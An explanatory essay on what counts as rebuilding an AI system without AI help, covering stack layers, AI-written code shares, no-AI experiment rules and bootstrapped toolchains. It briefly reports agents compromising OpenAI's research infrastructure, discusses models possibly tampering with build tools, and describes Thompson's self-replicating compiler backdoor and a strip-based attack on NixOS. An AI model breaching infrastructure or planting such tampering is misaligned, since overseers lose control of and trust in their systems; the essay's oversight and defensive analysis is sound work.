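# What counts as rebuilding an AI system without AI help when its tools and documentation were made by AI

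## Rebuild tests and the AI-made parts of a modern AI system

In a rebuild test, people try to reconstruct all or part of a working system under stated limits on the help they may take from AI. Here the system to be rebuilt, called the target system, is itself an AI system, meaning the equipment and programs that train a model and then run it for users. Ten years ago the limits would have been easy to state, because people had written nearly everything such a team would use. Engineers at the large AI laboratories now leave most of their coding to AI models. A team that stops using its chatbot for the exercise may still be using a compiler that a model patched last month and reading a manual that a model wrote. Whether its work counts as unassisted depends on which of these the rules exclude, and there are several defensible ways to write the rules.

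### A small stack, layer by layer

"The stack" is engineers' term for the layers of hardware and software needed to train a model and run it for users. In a modest example, a small team trains a language model on a single server and then lets a few hundred people use it.

The lowest layer is the chip, typically a graphics processor, which has thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel and runs only binary instructions. The next layer is the driver, a program that works with the operating system to send those instructions to the chip, allocate its memory and report its faults.

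People almost always write programs as source code, which is text in a programming language, and a compiler translates it into machine instructions. An assembler converts a readable shorthand for those instructions into binary, a linker joins separately translated pieces into one program, and build scripts run everything in the right order. Together, these programs are called the toolchain. A compiler is itself a program that an earlier compiler usually had to translate, so tracing a system's origins also involves tracing its chain of compilers.

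A library is a collection of ready-made routines that other programs use. The numerical library does the arithmetic that AI models consist of, mainly multiplying large tables of numbers. Its routines fit one kind of chip so closely that plainly written versions can run many times slower.

Training code uses the library to make the model. It starts with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and feeds in text a batch at a time. It compares the model's prediction of each next word with the word that follows, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After training, serving code loads the finished weights and runs the model to answer users' questions, producing each answer piece by piece. It also keeps many users' requests from interfering with each other.

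The documentation, which no machine runs, includes the chip maker's description of the chip's instructions, the library's reference pages, comments in source code, design documents that record why somebody chose one method over another, and notes on what to do when a training run fails.

A single line of training code draws on all of this. Suppose the line multiplies two tables of numbers. The library has a routine for that, which a compiler has already turned into binary instructions. The driver sends those instructions to the chip, which does the arithmetic. If the answer is wrong, the fault may be in any of those layers, and the engineer uses the manuals to find out which. A commercial system has more parts, including networks that connect thousands of chips and schedulers that allocate them, but each layer still depends on those below it.

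### How much of the code AI now writes

Google has published figures on AI-generated code over the longest period. The Decoder reported in *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* that AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024 and 50% by fall 2025. In April 2026, chief executive Sundar Pichai (2026) put the share at 75% in *Cloud Next ‘26*.

The change came faster at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its shared source code) in May 2026, up from the low single digits before the coding agent Claude Code came out in February 2025. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), a French trade report on the company's share-offering documents, gives 90% in its headline. The latest figure comes from 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写*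 (2026), a Chinese financial news brief on an amended version of those documents. The brief, which carries a notice that AI generated it, reports that Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026.

OpenAI's most recent figure is an estimate by its president, Greg Brockman, who told a conference in spring 2026 that AI was writing roughly 80% of the company's code. He added that "it's hard to know what percent is not", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026).

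These percentages measure different things. Google's figure covers new code that AI generated and engineers approved. Anthropic's figure for May covers lines merged into production, while its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more also included scripts and experimental code. Some of the remainder is not human work either, since Anthropic notes that the lines it does not credit to Claude include auto-generated code and other material that nobody wrote by hand. Estimates also differ within Anthropic. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a spokesperson gave a company-wide range of 70% to 90%.

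More important for a rebuild, these figures all measure AI's share of the code a company has recently added, not of all the code it runs. If a codebase holds ten million lines that people wrote and the company adds one million, three quarters of them by AI, then AI has written about 7% of the total. But that share can rise quickly. Anthropic reports that lines merged per engineer per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024, and that by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was merging eight times the 2024 amount. At that pace, an engineer merges as many lines in six months as in those four years. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, as Anthropic warns, but they are close to the right measure of who wrote the files.

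The laboratories' percentages also leave out most of the stack beneath their own code. Chip makers, operating-system vendors and open-source communities write the drivers, compilers and many of the libraries, and they adopted AI later and less evenly. Nolan reports that Microsoft's chief executive put the share of AI-written code at about 30% in April 2025, and a study in *Science* found that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions that US programmers posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. Both figures are old for this subject. Some compiler projects now ask contributors to label AI-written changes, but nobody has a reliable count of AI-written code for much of the lower stack.

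The share of code written by AI also leaves out designs, experiments and manuals. The closest thing to a wider measure is Anthropic's statement, reported in Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work. On the company's scale, Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request while a human supervises and approves the result.

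### Why anyone would want a rebuild test

One reason is a worry about skill. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who writes that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore". It also cites randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with AI help were worse at understanding its concepts, reading code and finding bugs than those who learned without it. Because the experiments tested people acquiring a skill, they don't show whether experienced engineers lose skills they already have.

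Staff also increasingly learn how a particular system works from AI rather than from colleagues. Anthropic's engineers and researchers said in a survey that they most often used Claude to fix code errors and learn about the codebase. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that attendance fell during 2026 at the office hours where teams helped researchers with failing experiments, and that one team stopped holding them. By mid-August, the research organization was running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. The staff therefore seldom have occasion to find out whether they could cope without the models, though this doesn't prove that they couldn't.

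Another reason is that a company may have to stop using or trusting its models at short notice. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and later restored the service with tighter restrictions. The measures it describes affected training and experiments, and it does not report that engineers lost their coding assistants. A worse incident could take those away too and raise doubts about code the same models had written earlier.

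A rebuild test checks whether anyone can explain a component or write it again, and it need not cover every layer to be useful. It is fair to object that no team could have rebuilt its entire stack before AI either. People who write training code have never known how to make a chip, and few could write a usable compiler. Specialists depend on other specialists, and nobody considers them less competent for it. But before AI, a person had written each component and could, in principle, explain it or write it again. If a model wrote a component and an engineer approved it, there may be no such person.

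No AI laboratory or public body appears to have published a rebuild test of this kind, so the rebuilds described below are hypothetical. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which staff explain their work to an auditor. Explaining a system is normally easier than rebuilding it, but they know of no published assurance regime for the most advanced AI that requires evidence of human understanding for development to continue.

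### Three claims a rebuild might support

People who ask for a rebuild test may want to establish different claims. The skill claim is that the particular people tested can do the work themselves. The origin claim is that the finished system neither contains nor depends on anything made by AI. The recovery claim is that the system could be restored if AI became unavailable or untrusted.

Suppose a company turns off all its models on a Friday and tells its operations staff to bring its chat service back on blank servers. They copy the source code from a backup, compile it, load the saved weights and have users connected again by Sunday night. That is good evidence for the recovery claim, at least for outages. It is hardly any evidence for the skill claim as applied to writing training or serving code, because the staff wrote none of that code and didn't need to know why it works. It is no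 evidence for the origin claim, since models wrote most of what the staff restored from the backup. And if the company had turned its models off because it no longer trusted them, it would have reason to suspect the backup too, so even the recovery claim would hold only for the kind of emergency the exercise imitated.

A test can also support either of the other two claims, about skill and origin, without showing that a company could recover its system. Four engineers who spend three months writing a training program for one server, with an AI-written compiler and library but no model to ask, show real skill at that layer, but little about whether a large service could be restored before its users leave. A technician who runs build scripts from 2018 on software and hardware from the same year may end up with a small model that no AI helped make. That would support the origin claim for that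 model, but the technician only had to start the scripts, and the model could not replace the system the company runs today.

Readers can't interpret a report that a team "passed" a rebuild test unless they know what the team had to produce, what it was allowed to use, and which claim the organizers were testing.

### Live help, inherited work and three versions of the test

AI can contribute to a rebuild either during it or beforehand. Live AI help is output that a model produces during the rebuild, in response to the work. For example, a chatbot might diagnose a training run that keeps crashing after an engineer pastes in the error message. Inherited AI work is code, text or designs that AI produced before the rebuild began and that the team now uses. The same diagnosis would be inherited if the engineer found it in a troubleshooting guide that a model wrote last year.

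The distinction between a live model and an AI-written guide is worth keeping, even though both might show the engineer the same words. A live model can take in the details of a particular crash, answer a follow-up question, and try again when its first suggestion fails. With a fixed guide, the engineer has to recognize which entry applies and notice when none does, which is part of the skill under test. Live help also disappears in an outage, while a guide on a local disk remains available.

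The three versions of the test compared here all forbid live AI help. They differ in whether the team may use existing AI-made tools (compilers, libraries and other software) and AI-made documents (comments, manuals and design documents). The strict version forbids both. The tool-permitted version allows only the tools, and the documentation-permitted version allows only the documents.

| Version | Live AI help | AI-made tools | AI-made documents |
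|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | No | No | No |
| Tool-permitted | No | Yes | No |
| Documentation-permitted | No | No | Yes |
| Both permitted | No | Yes | Yes |

The switches are separate because tools and documents affect a program in different ways. An AI-written compiler shapes every program it compiles, whether or not anyone on the team knows how the compiler works. An AI-written manual affects the finished program only through the people who read it. An organizer who cares mainly about the product will therefore worry more about the compiler, while one who cares about what the staff know will worry more about the manual.

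Even in the tool-permitted version of the test, the team may not copy what it is supposed to rebuild. If the team has to rebuild the numerical library, installing the existing AI-written one does not count. If the target is only the training and serving code, the team may install the library. Because the same library can be a tool in one test and part of the target in another, the organizers have to list what the team must rebuild before they set either switch.

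Both switches can also be on, as when an office's model service goes down for an afternoon. The staff cannot ask a model anything, but they still have all the software and documents that models produced earlier. This is the easiest of the four settings to run, because the organizers have to cut off live help but do not have to find out which files a model wrote.

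## Help from AI while the work is under way

All versions of the rebuild test forbid live AI help, so the organizers need a definition precise enough to settle whether a particular editor feature is allowed. "No AI" is too loose, because search engines and translation services also contain trained models, and a team could get help from them without using a chatbot.

Under a more exact rule, output counts as live AI help if a trained model produces it after the team learns what it must rebuild, it depends on the team's work, and it reaches the team by any route. The period has to start when the team learns the task, because otherwise the engineers could have a model plan the whole job before they begin work. The last condition includes indirect routes, such as a friend reading a chatbot's answer over the phone.

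Researchers who measure how much AI helps people have had to write similar rules for comparison groups that work without AI. They faced most of the same hard cases, although their experiments were not rebuild tests and some were in biology.

### Autocomplete, search and translation

Ordinary autocomplete finishes names that already exist in the code. If a program has a function called "add two numbers", typing the first few letters brings up the rest. AI autocomplete can also write the line inside the function that does the adding. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When AI was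 forbidden, developers could still use ordinary autocomplete, but not autocomplete based on a large language model.

The definition above is slightly stricter, since it also excludes a small trained model that only reorders the list of matching names. Organizers can avoid the argument by allowing only completion that matches letters, and the team loses very little as a result.

Search engines are harder to classify because large ones use trained models to interpret queries and rank pages. When an engineer searches for an error message during the rebuild, a model computes a new ranking in response, and the engineer uses it. Under a literal reading of the definition, such a search engine is a live AI system even when it shows only links. Becker and colleagues allowed search engines anyway, while noting that these "sometimes use AI under the hood".

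There is a good case for allowing search engines that use AI to rank results. The ranking adds no text of its own, and the engineer still has to read the pages and judge which one fits. Without search, the team would also have less to work with than engineers had in 2015, and nobody could tell whether a failure came from losing AI or from losing search. But if the top result is the fix, the ranking has done part of the diagnosis by connecting a symptom to its cause. For a test of skill, it is sensible to allow ranking as a named exception and report it. Organizers who can't accept that exception would need to give the team a local collection of documents with a plain word search.

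An AI summary above the search results is easier to classify, because a model wrote it to answer the query. The search engine may have stored it from someone else's identical query, but the team can't tell, so the summary should count as live help. The METR rules don't settle this case, because they barred generative AI but allowed search engines, and the summary is generative AI delivered through a search engine.

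Later experiments dealt directly with AI search summaries. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, followed 153 novices through eight weeks of laboratory tasks for the research group Active Site. The 76 people in the comparison group could use the web, but the researchers blocked AI tools and search summaries on the devices they handed out and on the network. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, an experiment by Scale AI and SecureBio, relied on telling people in the no-AI condition to use Google's "Web" tab, which lists plain results. At the University of New South Wales, Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave one group of students Google with its AI features switched off in the browser and blocked the major AI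 sites.

Blocking AI tools works better than telling people not to use them, because nobody has to remember the rule. But a block stops only the tools that the researchers thought of, and many ordinary programs now include an AI feature.

Machine translation during the rebuild is live AI help, because a trained model is working on text the team has chosen. A team might need it if the fullest description of a chip's instructions is in Chinese and nobody on the team reads Chinese. A ban on generative AI, like METR's, would cover a translator built on a language model but might not cover an older translator. A faithful translation contains no engineering advice, and forbidding it would turn part of the exercise into a language test. However, a chatbot asked to translate the manual may also correct or explain it. The cleanest solution is to have a person translate the documents beforehand. If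 a machine translates them before the team learns its task, the translation is an AI-made document, which the team may read only if the rules permit such documents.

### A colleague outside the room

An engineer gets stuck and phones a former colleague, who asks a chatbot and passes the answer on as personal advice. This counts as live AI help, even though nobody on the team has used an AI tool and the engineer may believe the help was human.

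The organizers cannot see whether a colleague on the phone is using AI, so in practice they have to control the call. To keep out all outside help, human or not, Hong and colleagues barred email and messaging, and let their comparison group read discussion forums but not post, comment or vote. The same rule would also be useful in a rebuild test, because a reply on a forum may come from a model. Zhang and colleagues also recruited experts as a benchmark and let them use any resources "except the assistance of LLMs or colleagues". The METR developers worked under looser conditions. They were making real changes to shared projects, and another developer typically reviewed each change, so they could still have received AI-assisted comments from a reviewer.

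| Experiment | Search without AI | AI summaries | Help from other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Any search engine | Unsettled | Normal project review |
| Hong and colleagues | Any search engine | Block on devices and network | Forums to read only; no email or messaging |
| Zhang and colleagues | Standard web search | Instruction to use the "Web" tab | No colleagues for the expert group |
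| Bergh and Vassar | Google only | Off in the browser | Limited hints from a researcher |

A team normally does a rebuild, so banning all help from colleagues would make little sense. The organizers can fix the list of team members, hold them all to the same rule, and send any outside questions through a recorded channel to people who have also agreed to that rule. Bergh and Vassar limited help in a similar way on a small scale. When a student seemed to have made no progress for ten minutes, a researcher could clarify the task or offer a conceptual hint but could not supply code. Researchers gave this help four times.

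In a real emergency, the staff would phone anyone who might help, including the chip maker. A recovery test could therefore allow such calls, provided the people called could still answer without AI in the emergency the test simulates.

None of these rules removes all AI from the web. For *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who had run experiments of this kind. They warn that both AI-written web pages and the AI inside search engines can influence a comparison group. By the definition used here, such a page is inherited unless a model wrote it in response to the team's question, so a team can receive no live AI help and still spend the day reading text that models wrote. If the rules also forbid AI-made documents, blocking chatbots and summaries is not enough, and the organizers may have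 to replace the open web with an archive that has a cut-off date.

### How often people broke the rules

Becker and colleagues asked developers to record their screens, and found AI use in three of 54 labeled recordings of no-AI tasks, or about 6%. At least one of the three looked accidental. Some developers kept a separate editor for the no-AI tasks to avoid using AI by accident. The researchers also dropped one developer for widespread cheating and excluded that person's tasks from the results.

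In the Active Site experiment, 4 of the 76 people in the comparison group admitted in exit surveys that they had used AI tools in up to a quarter of their sessions. Excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

The two percentages are close, but one is the share of tasks in which someone saw AI use on a recording, and the other is the share of people who admitted to it. Both could be too low for a longer exercise, because METR's labelers started with the shorter recordings and a survey misses anyone who prefers not to say. Zhang and colleagues logged every model call on their own platform but could not rule out AI use elsewhere. They argued that most people doing the written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they worked on site for hourly pay with no performance bonus.

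That argument would not carry over to a rebuild test, because the engineers and their employer would probably both want to pass. Each breach would also matter more. A few AI-assisted tasks barely change an average over a hundred tasks, but a rebuilt system works only if its parts work together, so one answer from a model at the hardest step could turn a failure into a pass.

If a rebuild consists of 40 tasks, each with the 1-in-18 chance of AI use that METR's recordings suggest, the chance that at least one task involves AI is 1 − (17/18)⁴⁰, or about 90%. This assumes the tasks are independent. The figure would be lower if breaches cluster in a few people, as they probably do, judging by the developer METR dropped, but organizers should still expect to find some breaches.

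McCaslin and colleagues recommend monitoring, for example with software on the participants' devices, and reporting both the precautions and any notable breaches. Besides deterring AI use, monitoring can show which component an engineer was working on when the AI feature came on, so the organizers can have the team redo that component and keep the rest of the test.

### Who agrees to work without AI

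In METR's second experiment, which began in August 2025, many developers did not want to work without AI, a problem that blocking network access cannot solve. METR (2026) had data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks, but concluded that the results did not reliably show how much AI was helping. Some developers declined to take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One wrote, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", when the same work would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

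In METR's 2025 experiment, AI made tasks take 19% longer. In the follow-up, tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had returned from the earlier study and 4% less for new recruits, though the uncertainty ranges for both groups included no effect. METR believes the true saving was larger, because the tasks missing from the follow-up were probably the ones on which AI would have saved the most time.

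In a rebuild test, the same reluctance would make people look more capable without AI than they are. At a company with 100 engineers, 60 might be able to rebuild a certain component unaided. If half of those 60 volunteer for the test but only 4 of the other 40 do, 30 of the 34 volunteers would pass. The company would then report a pass rate of 88%, when the true figure for its staff is 60%. If volunteers could also choose their component, they would tend to choose one they can still rebuild by hand, which would raise the pass rate further.

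The organizers shouldn't simply count everyone who declines as a failure, because some may be reluctant rather than unable. The developer who avoided 20-hour tasks could presumably have finished them, and METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which it thinks contributed to the problem. The organizers should draw both the people and the components by lot, run the test in paid working time, and report how many of the people drawn refused or dropped out. An employer can arrange this far more easily than METR could with open-source developers. Hong and colleagues set a precedent for handling people who start and then leave. Their main analysis kept all 153 participants and treated the 25 who left early or missed too many sessions as not having completed the tasks.

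People are poor judges of how much AI helps them, so asking the staff whether they could manage without it would be easier but unreliable. The developers in METR's first experiment thought AI had cut their time by 20%, but they had taken longer with it.

### Whether finding the right file is part of the skill

The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues proposed in October 2026 would allow limited use of AI. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as a change to the way a company trains its models, and the meeting lasts perhaps ninety minutes. For every important aspect of the work, at least one of the people responsible has to give an adequate answer. If they fail, the company must hold back any release that depends on the work until they have closed the gap. During the meeting they may use AI assistants to navigate and display the work, but not to analyze it or produce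 answers. If the auditors notice any other use of AI, they may treat the answer as showing no understanding.

This rule is reasonable for an audit. The code already exists, and the auditor wants to hear an explanation and would learn little from watching an engineer browse folders.

In a rebuild, navigation can be a much larger part of the job. An engineer might ask an assistant to open the file that sets the learning rate, which controls how far each training step adjusts the weights. This is clerical work that an ordinary text search could do. The engineer might also ask for the code that could make the model's errors jump after a restart. To choose which file to show, the assistant has to work out what could cause the jump, which means it has made a diagnosis even if it displays only the file.

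METR's researchers classed this kind of search as AI use. Their instructions for labeling screen recordings list searching a codebase for an implementation detail as one purpose for which a developer might use AI, so an action that an audit permits would have broken the rules of a no-AI task. The recordings also suggest that AI takes over some of this work. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for and reading information, and spent time prompting the model and reviewing its output instead.

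A rebuild test should therefore allow search by file name or exact wording, which needs no model, and exclude search by meaning. This distinction matters most when the team may consult a large existing library or an old version of the system. It hardly matters in a test that imitates an outage, since the assistant would be unavailable.

### What people learned from AI beforehand

An engineer may use knowledge gained from a chatbot last year, such as how to divide a training run among several chips. Such knowledge is neither live AI help nor inherited AI work, and the experiments did not exclude it. In METR's first study, 93% of the developers had used language models before. Hong and colleagues even gave all participants four hours of training in using AI before dividing them into groups.

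Learning a method from a model during the work doesn't undermine the skill claim, because someone who can now apply the method alone has the skill. It is more of a problem for the origin claim, because the finished system may contain an idea that its builder first met in a chatbot's answer. Excluding such ideas would require engineers who had never learned anything from AI, directly or through a colleague, and nobody could verify that they hadn't. An origin claim can therefore be checked only if it is about files and tools, not about where people learned what they know.

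An engineer could memorize a model-written routine on Sunday and type it out on Monday without bringing any AI-made file into the room. The definition covers this if the engineer already knew the assignment when the model wrote the routine, because the period without AI help had begun. That rule is hard to enforce at home. Hong and colleagues forbade all study of the laboratory tasks between sessions. Bodkin and colleagues propose giving people too little notice of an audit to fill gaps in their knowledge, requiring them to say when an answer rests on something they learned after doing the work, and letting auditors depart from their prepared questions to expose rehearsed replies. The organizers of a rebuild could announce the component only on the morning of the test and alter its specification, so that the engineer would have to understand a memorized routine well enough to adapt it.

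### How long AI use should stop before the test

People who have just lost an AI assistant may perform worse than if they had never had one. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments that tested this with 1,222 people recruited online. One group worked through a series of problems with a sidebar chatbot that already had each problem and its solution, while the other group worked without AI. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave both groups three more problems. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping a problem suggested that the person had given up.

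| Experiment | People recruited | Solved at the end: after AI / never had AI | Skipped at the end: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 354 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 667 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 201 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first result probably overstates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with a chatbot could pass that check by copying its answers. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone with a pretest before introducing the chatbot. The gap in solved problems shrank to six points, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

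In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the group that never had AI. Because people chose how to use the chatbot, this doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the difference.

The participants were members of the public who did fractions and reading exercises after a few minutes with a chatbot, which makes them very different from engineers who have worked with AI for years. Still, the results give a reason to worry that a test that starts as soon as the assistant is turned off will measure people at their worst. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so the results don't show how long the effect lasts.

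Bergh and Vassar had students write short programs in C, using either ChatGPT or plain web search, and tested their memory of the work both immediately and after 48 hours. The ChatGPT group wrote better code, scoring 89% against 69%, but remembered less of it, scoring 41% against 53% immediately and 39% against 52% after 48 hours. There was little reason to expect the wait to close this gap, because time away from ChatGPT can't restore details that a student never took in. The students did not have to write another program unaided, so the experiment doesn't show whether their ability to do so would have recovered.

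There is no experimental basis here for requiring staff to spend a week or a month without AI before a test. The length of any break should depend on the claim being tested. A recovery test should have no break, because outages come without warning and staff would have to start in whatever condition they were in.

To check the skill claim, the organizers could test people on comparable components twice, on the first day without AI and again after several weeks of ordinary work without it. A large improvement would suggest that the engineers had been out of practice rather than ignorant, though they might also have used those weeks to learn the subject. Bodkin and colleagues suggest two months as a reasonable time for a team to regain its understanding of an important system after the expert on it leaves, though this figure is a judgment rather than a measurement. A team that passes only after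 that long may have shown that it can relearn the work, not that it could do it when the test was announced.

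## The strict version: no AI-made part anywhere in the chain

The strict version of the rebuild test forbids AI-made tools and documents as well as live AI help. Tools cause most of the difficulty, because programmers make them with other tools. Programmers may write all of a compiler's code themselves but rely on a library that a model wrote, or write a driver by hand but compile it with an AI-written compiler.

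To treat such cases consistently, the rule has to be recursive. It excludes a part if AI made it or if its makers used anything the rule excludes. To check a training program, an organizer looks at who wrote it, then at the compiler that translated it, then at the compiler that translated that compiler, and so on until they reach something a person made without software.

### How one library excludes four parts out of five

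Suppose a team's software has five parts, and a model wrote only one, the parsing library, which splits source code into words and symbols so that a compiler can work with it.

| Part | Who wrote it | What its makers used | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembler | People | Bytes entered by hand | Allows |
| Parsing library | AI | Assembler | Excludes |
| Compiler | People | Assembler, parsing library | Excludes |
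| Training program | People | Compiler | Excludes |
| Serving program | People | Compiler | Excludes |

The compiler fails the strict version because it contains the library, and the training and serving programs fail because the compiler translated them. Only the assembler passes. Still, the problem is easier to fix than the table suggests. Once somebody has rewritten the library by hand, the team can rebuild the compiler and both programs from their existing source code, which people wrote.

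A weaker rule would apply only to the finished system, which in this example means the training and serving programs the team installs on its servers. It allows the compiler, which stays on the engineers' machines, and the parsing library, which stays inside the compiler. It is also far easier to apply, since the organizers need only a list of the installed software. If they only want to know whether AI-written code is running on the servers, the weaker rule is enough. But it depends on tools leaving nothing important behind in the programs they make, and that isn't always true.

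### How a build tool can alter everything made after it

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described the classic counterexample in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust". *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) recounts how he changed a C compiler so that it added a secret way in whenever it compiled the login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code could have found that change, so he added a second one that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. Thompson could then delete both from the source, and each new compiler would still contain them because a tampered compiler had compiled it. He tried this on another group at Bell Labs, which never noticed.

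The same thing can happen with a tool that isn't a compiler. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with strip, a utility that removes unneeded information from finished programs. NixOS, a version of the Linux operating system, builds its software from source with the help of a few prebuilt programs. By default it runs strip on every package it builds, including each new copy of strip. The researchers tampered with one prebuilt copy. Every later copy was built from unmodified source but still carried the change, which spread to almost every program in a complete graphical installer. The finished build tools no longer referred to the prebuilt programs, so an organizer applying the weaker rule would have had no reason to check the tampered copy.

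People designed both of these attacks, and neither is evidence that an AI-written compiler has ever carried one. Ordinary bugs are less persistent because they don't copy themselves into the next compiler after somebody corrects the source. The value of the recursive rule therefore depends on the purpose of the test. If a company no longer trusts its models, it needs a build tool's whole history, because one of the models may have tampered with the tool. It would gain almost nothing from investigating who wrote the compiler's parsing library if it only wanted to know whether its engineers can write a training program.

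### What counts as using something

A workable rule counts any program that produced or altered the part's bytes, along with the operating system and hardware that program ran on. The phrase "anything its makers used" is too broad, because read literally it would include their email program. The operating system counts because, as Wheeler points out, an attacker could hide the tampering there or in a library instead of in the compiler. An ordinary text editor can be left out, since the author can read back what it saved.

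The organizers should apply a looser rule to documents and consider only who wrote the words. It would be silly to exclude a manual that a person wrote word for word just because their word processor contains some AI-written code.

Another problem is that compilers can depend on each other in a circle. Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), gives the example of a Java compiler written in C and a C compiler written in Java, each of which needs the other. The circle disappears if the organizers treat every build as a separate part. This year's Java compiler was compiled with last year's C compiler, which was compiled with an older Java compiler, and the earliest build must have come from something else.

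### Machine-designed parts older than coding agents

Software from before 2025, when coding agents became common, can still contain parts made by AI. Mankowitz et al. (2023) describe AlphaDev, a program that learned to find faster ways of sorting items. They set up the task as a single-player game and trained AlphaDev by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards through trial and error. AlphaDev found short sorting routines that beat the best human-written ones the researchers knew of, and the routines went into the standard C++ library of LLVM, a widely used open-source collection of compilers and libraries.

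Under the recursive rule, these routines could exclude much other software. A compiler that sorts anything contains AI-made code if its makers built it with a release of that library that includes the routines. The rule would then exclude the compiler and everything it translates, even a program written in 1995 that sorts nothing, if the team recompiled it with that compiler. Libraries change, so the organizers would have to check which release the compiler's makers used.

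Compilers and processors can also depend on trained models. A compiler can use one instead of a handwritten formula to decide when to inline a short function, which means copying it into the place that calls it. Trained models can also help design circuits or arrange them on a chip. If a trained model had helped design a team's processor, the strict rule would exclude the processor and every program the team had compiled on it. Rewriting the software wouldn't help, because the team would need a different chip and would have to find out how its manufacturer had designed that one too.

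It matters whether a narrow optimizer counts as "AI". Google DeepMind (2023) introduced its optimizer AlphaDev as an AI system. The definition of live AI help also covers any trained model, so a narrower definition for inherited work would need a reason.

There is a decent argument for exempting narrow systems like AlphaDev. It could not take a request in English, explain a crash or write a compiler, so an engineer who uses its sorting routine still does all the work that a rebuild is supposed to test. The output is also small enough to check completely. A routine that sorts three numbers by comparing them has only 13 cases, counting ties, and a person can go through them in a few minutes. Even a company that distrusted every AI model it had used could verify such a routine. Checking a chip layout or thousands of inlining decisions would be much harder, but a model that only arranges circuits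 or chooses functions to copy still doesn't do the engineers' thinking for them.

An exception for narrow optimizers also lets the organizers avoid fruitless arguments about what counts as learning. NVIDIA's *CompileIQ*, for instance, describes a tool that tunes the settings of the company's compilers and comes with premade configurations. Such a tool could try many settings and keep the fastest, which requires no trained model, or it could use a model trained to predict good settings. An engineer who receives the settings file may not be able to tell which method produced it, and the difference doesn't matter for a test of skill.

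For claims about skill or recovery, it is reasonable to exclude code and text from general-purpose models and list narrow optimizers as an exception. Claims about origin are stricter. If a company says its system depends on nothing made by AI, a sorting routine found by AlphaDev makes that statement false. The company could instead say that no general-purpose model wrote any part of the system, a narrower claim that it might be able to support.

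### Growing a toolchain from a seed

When nobody can establish the history of an existing compiler, a team can build a new one from a seed, a starting program so small that a person can read it byte by byte. *Trusting trust*, by the defense technology company Helsing, describes one such project, stage0-posix, whose seed, hex0, is 256 bytes long. Helix, a compiler project that its owner declared complete from the seed upward in June 2026, uses the same sequence of early stages with a 299-byte seed. Helix's *Nine rungs from 299 bytes to a compiler* lists the size and purpose of each stage.

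| Stage | Size in bytes | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| hex0 | 299 | Turns typed hexadecimal digits into bytes |
| hex1 | 622 | Adds one-character labels |
| hex2 | 1,519 | Adds longer labels and links pieces together |
| catm | 299 | Joins files |
| M0 | 1,684 | Lets programmers define short names for instructions |
| cc_amd64 | 17,976 | Compiles a minimal form of C |
| M2-Planet | 200,561 | Compiles a fuller form of C |

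Anyone can write a byte as two hexadecimal digits, which run from 0 to 9 and then from A to F. A programmer types the bytes of the next program, hex1, into a text file as pairs of digits, and hex0 turns the file into a program that the computer can run. With hex1, a jump to another part of a program can refer to a label instead of a distance in bytes, which saves the programmer some counting. With M0, the programmer can write an instruction's name instead of its digits. This makes it practical to write a small C compiler, and with that a larger one. Each stage needs source code in a notation that an earlier stage can process. From M2-Planet, the chain that Helsing describes continues to GCC, one of the most widely used C compilers.

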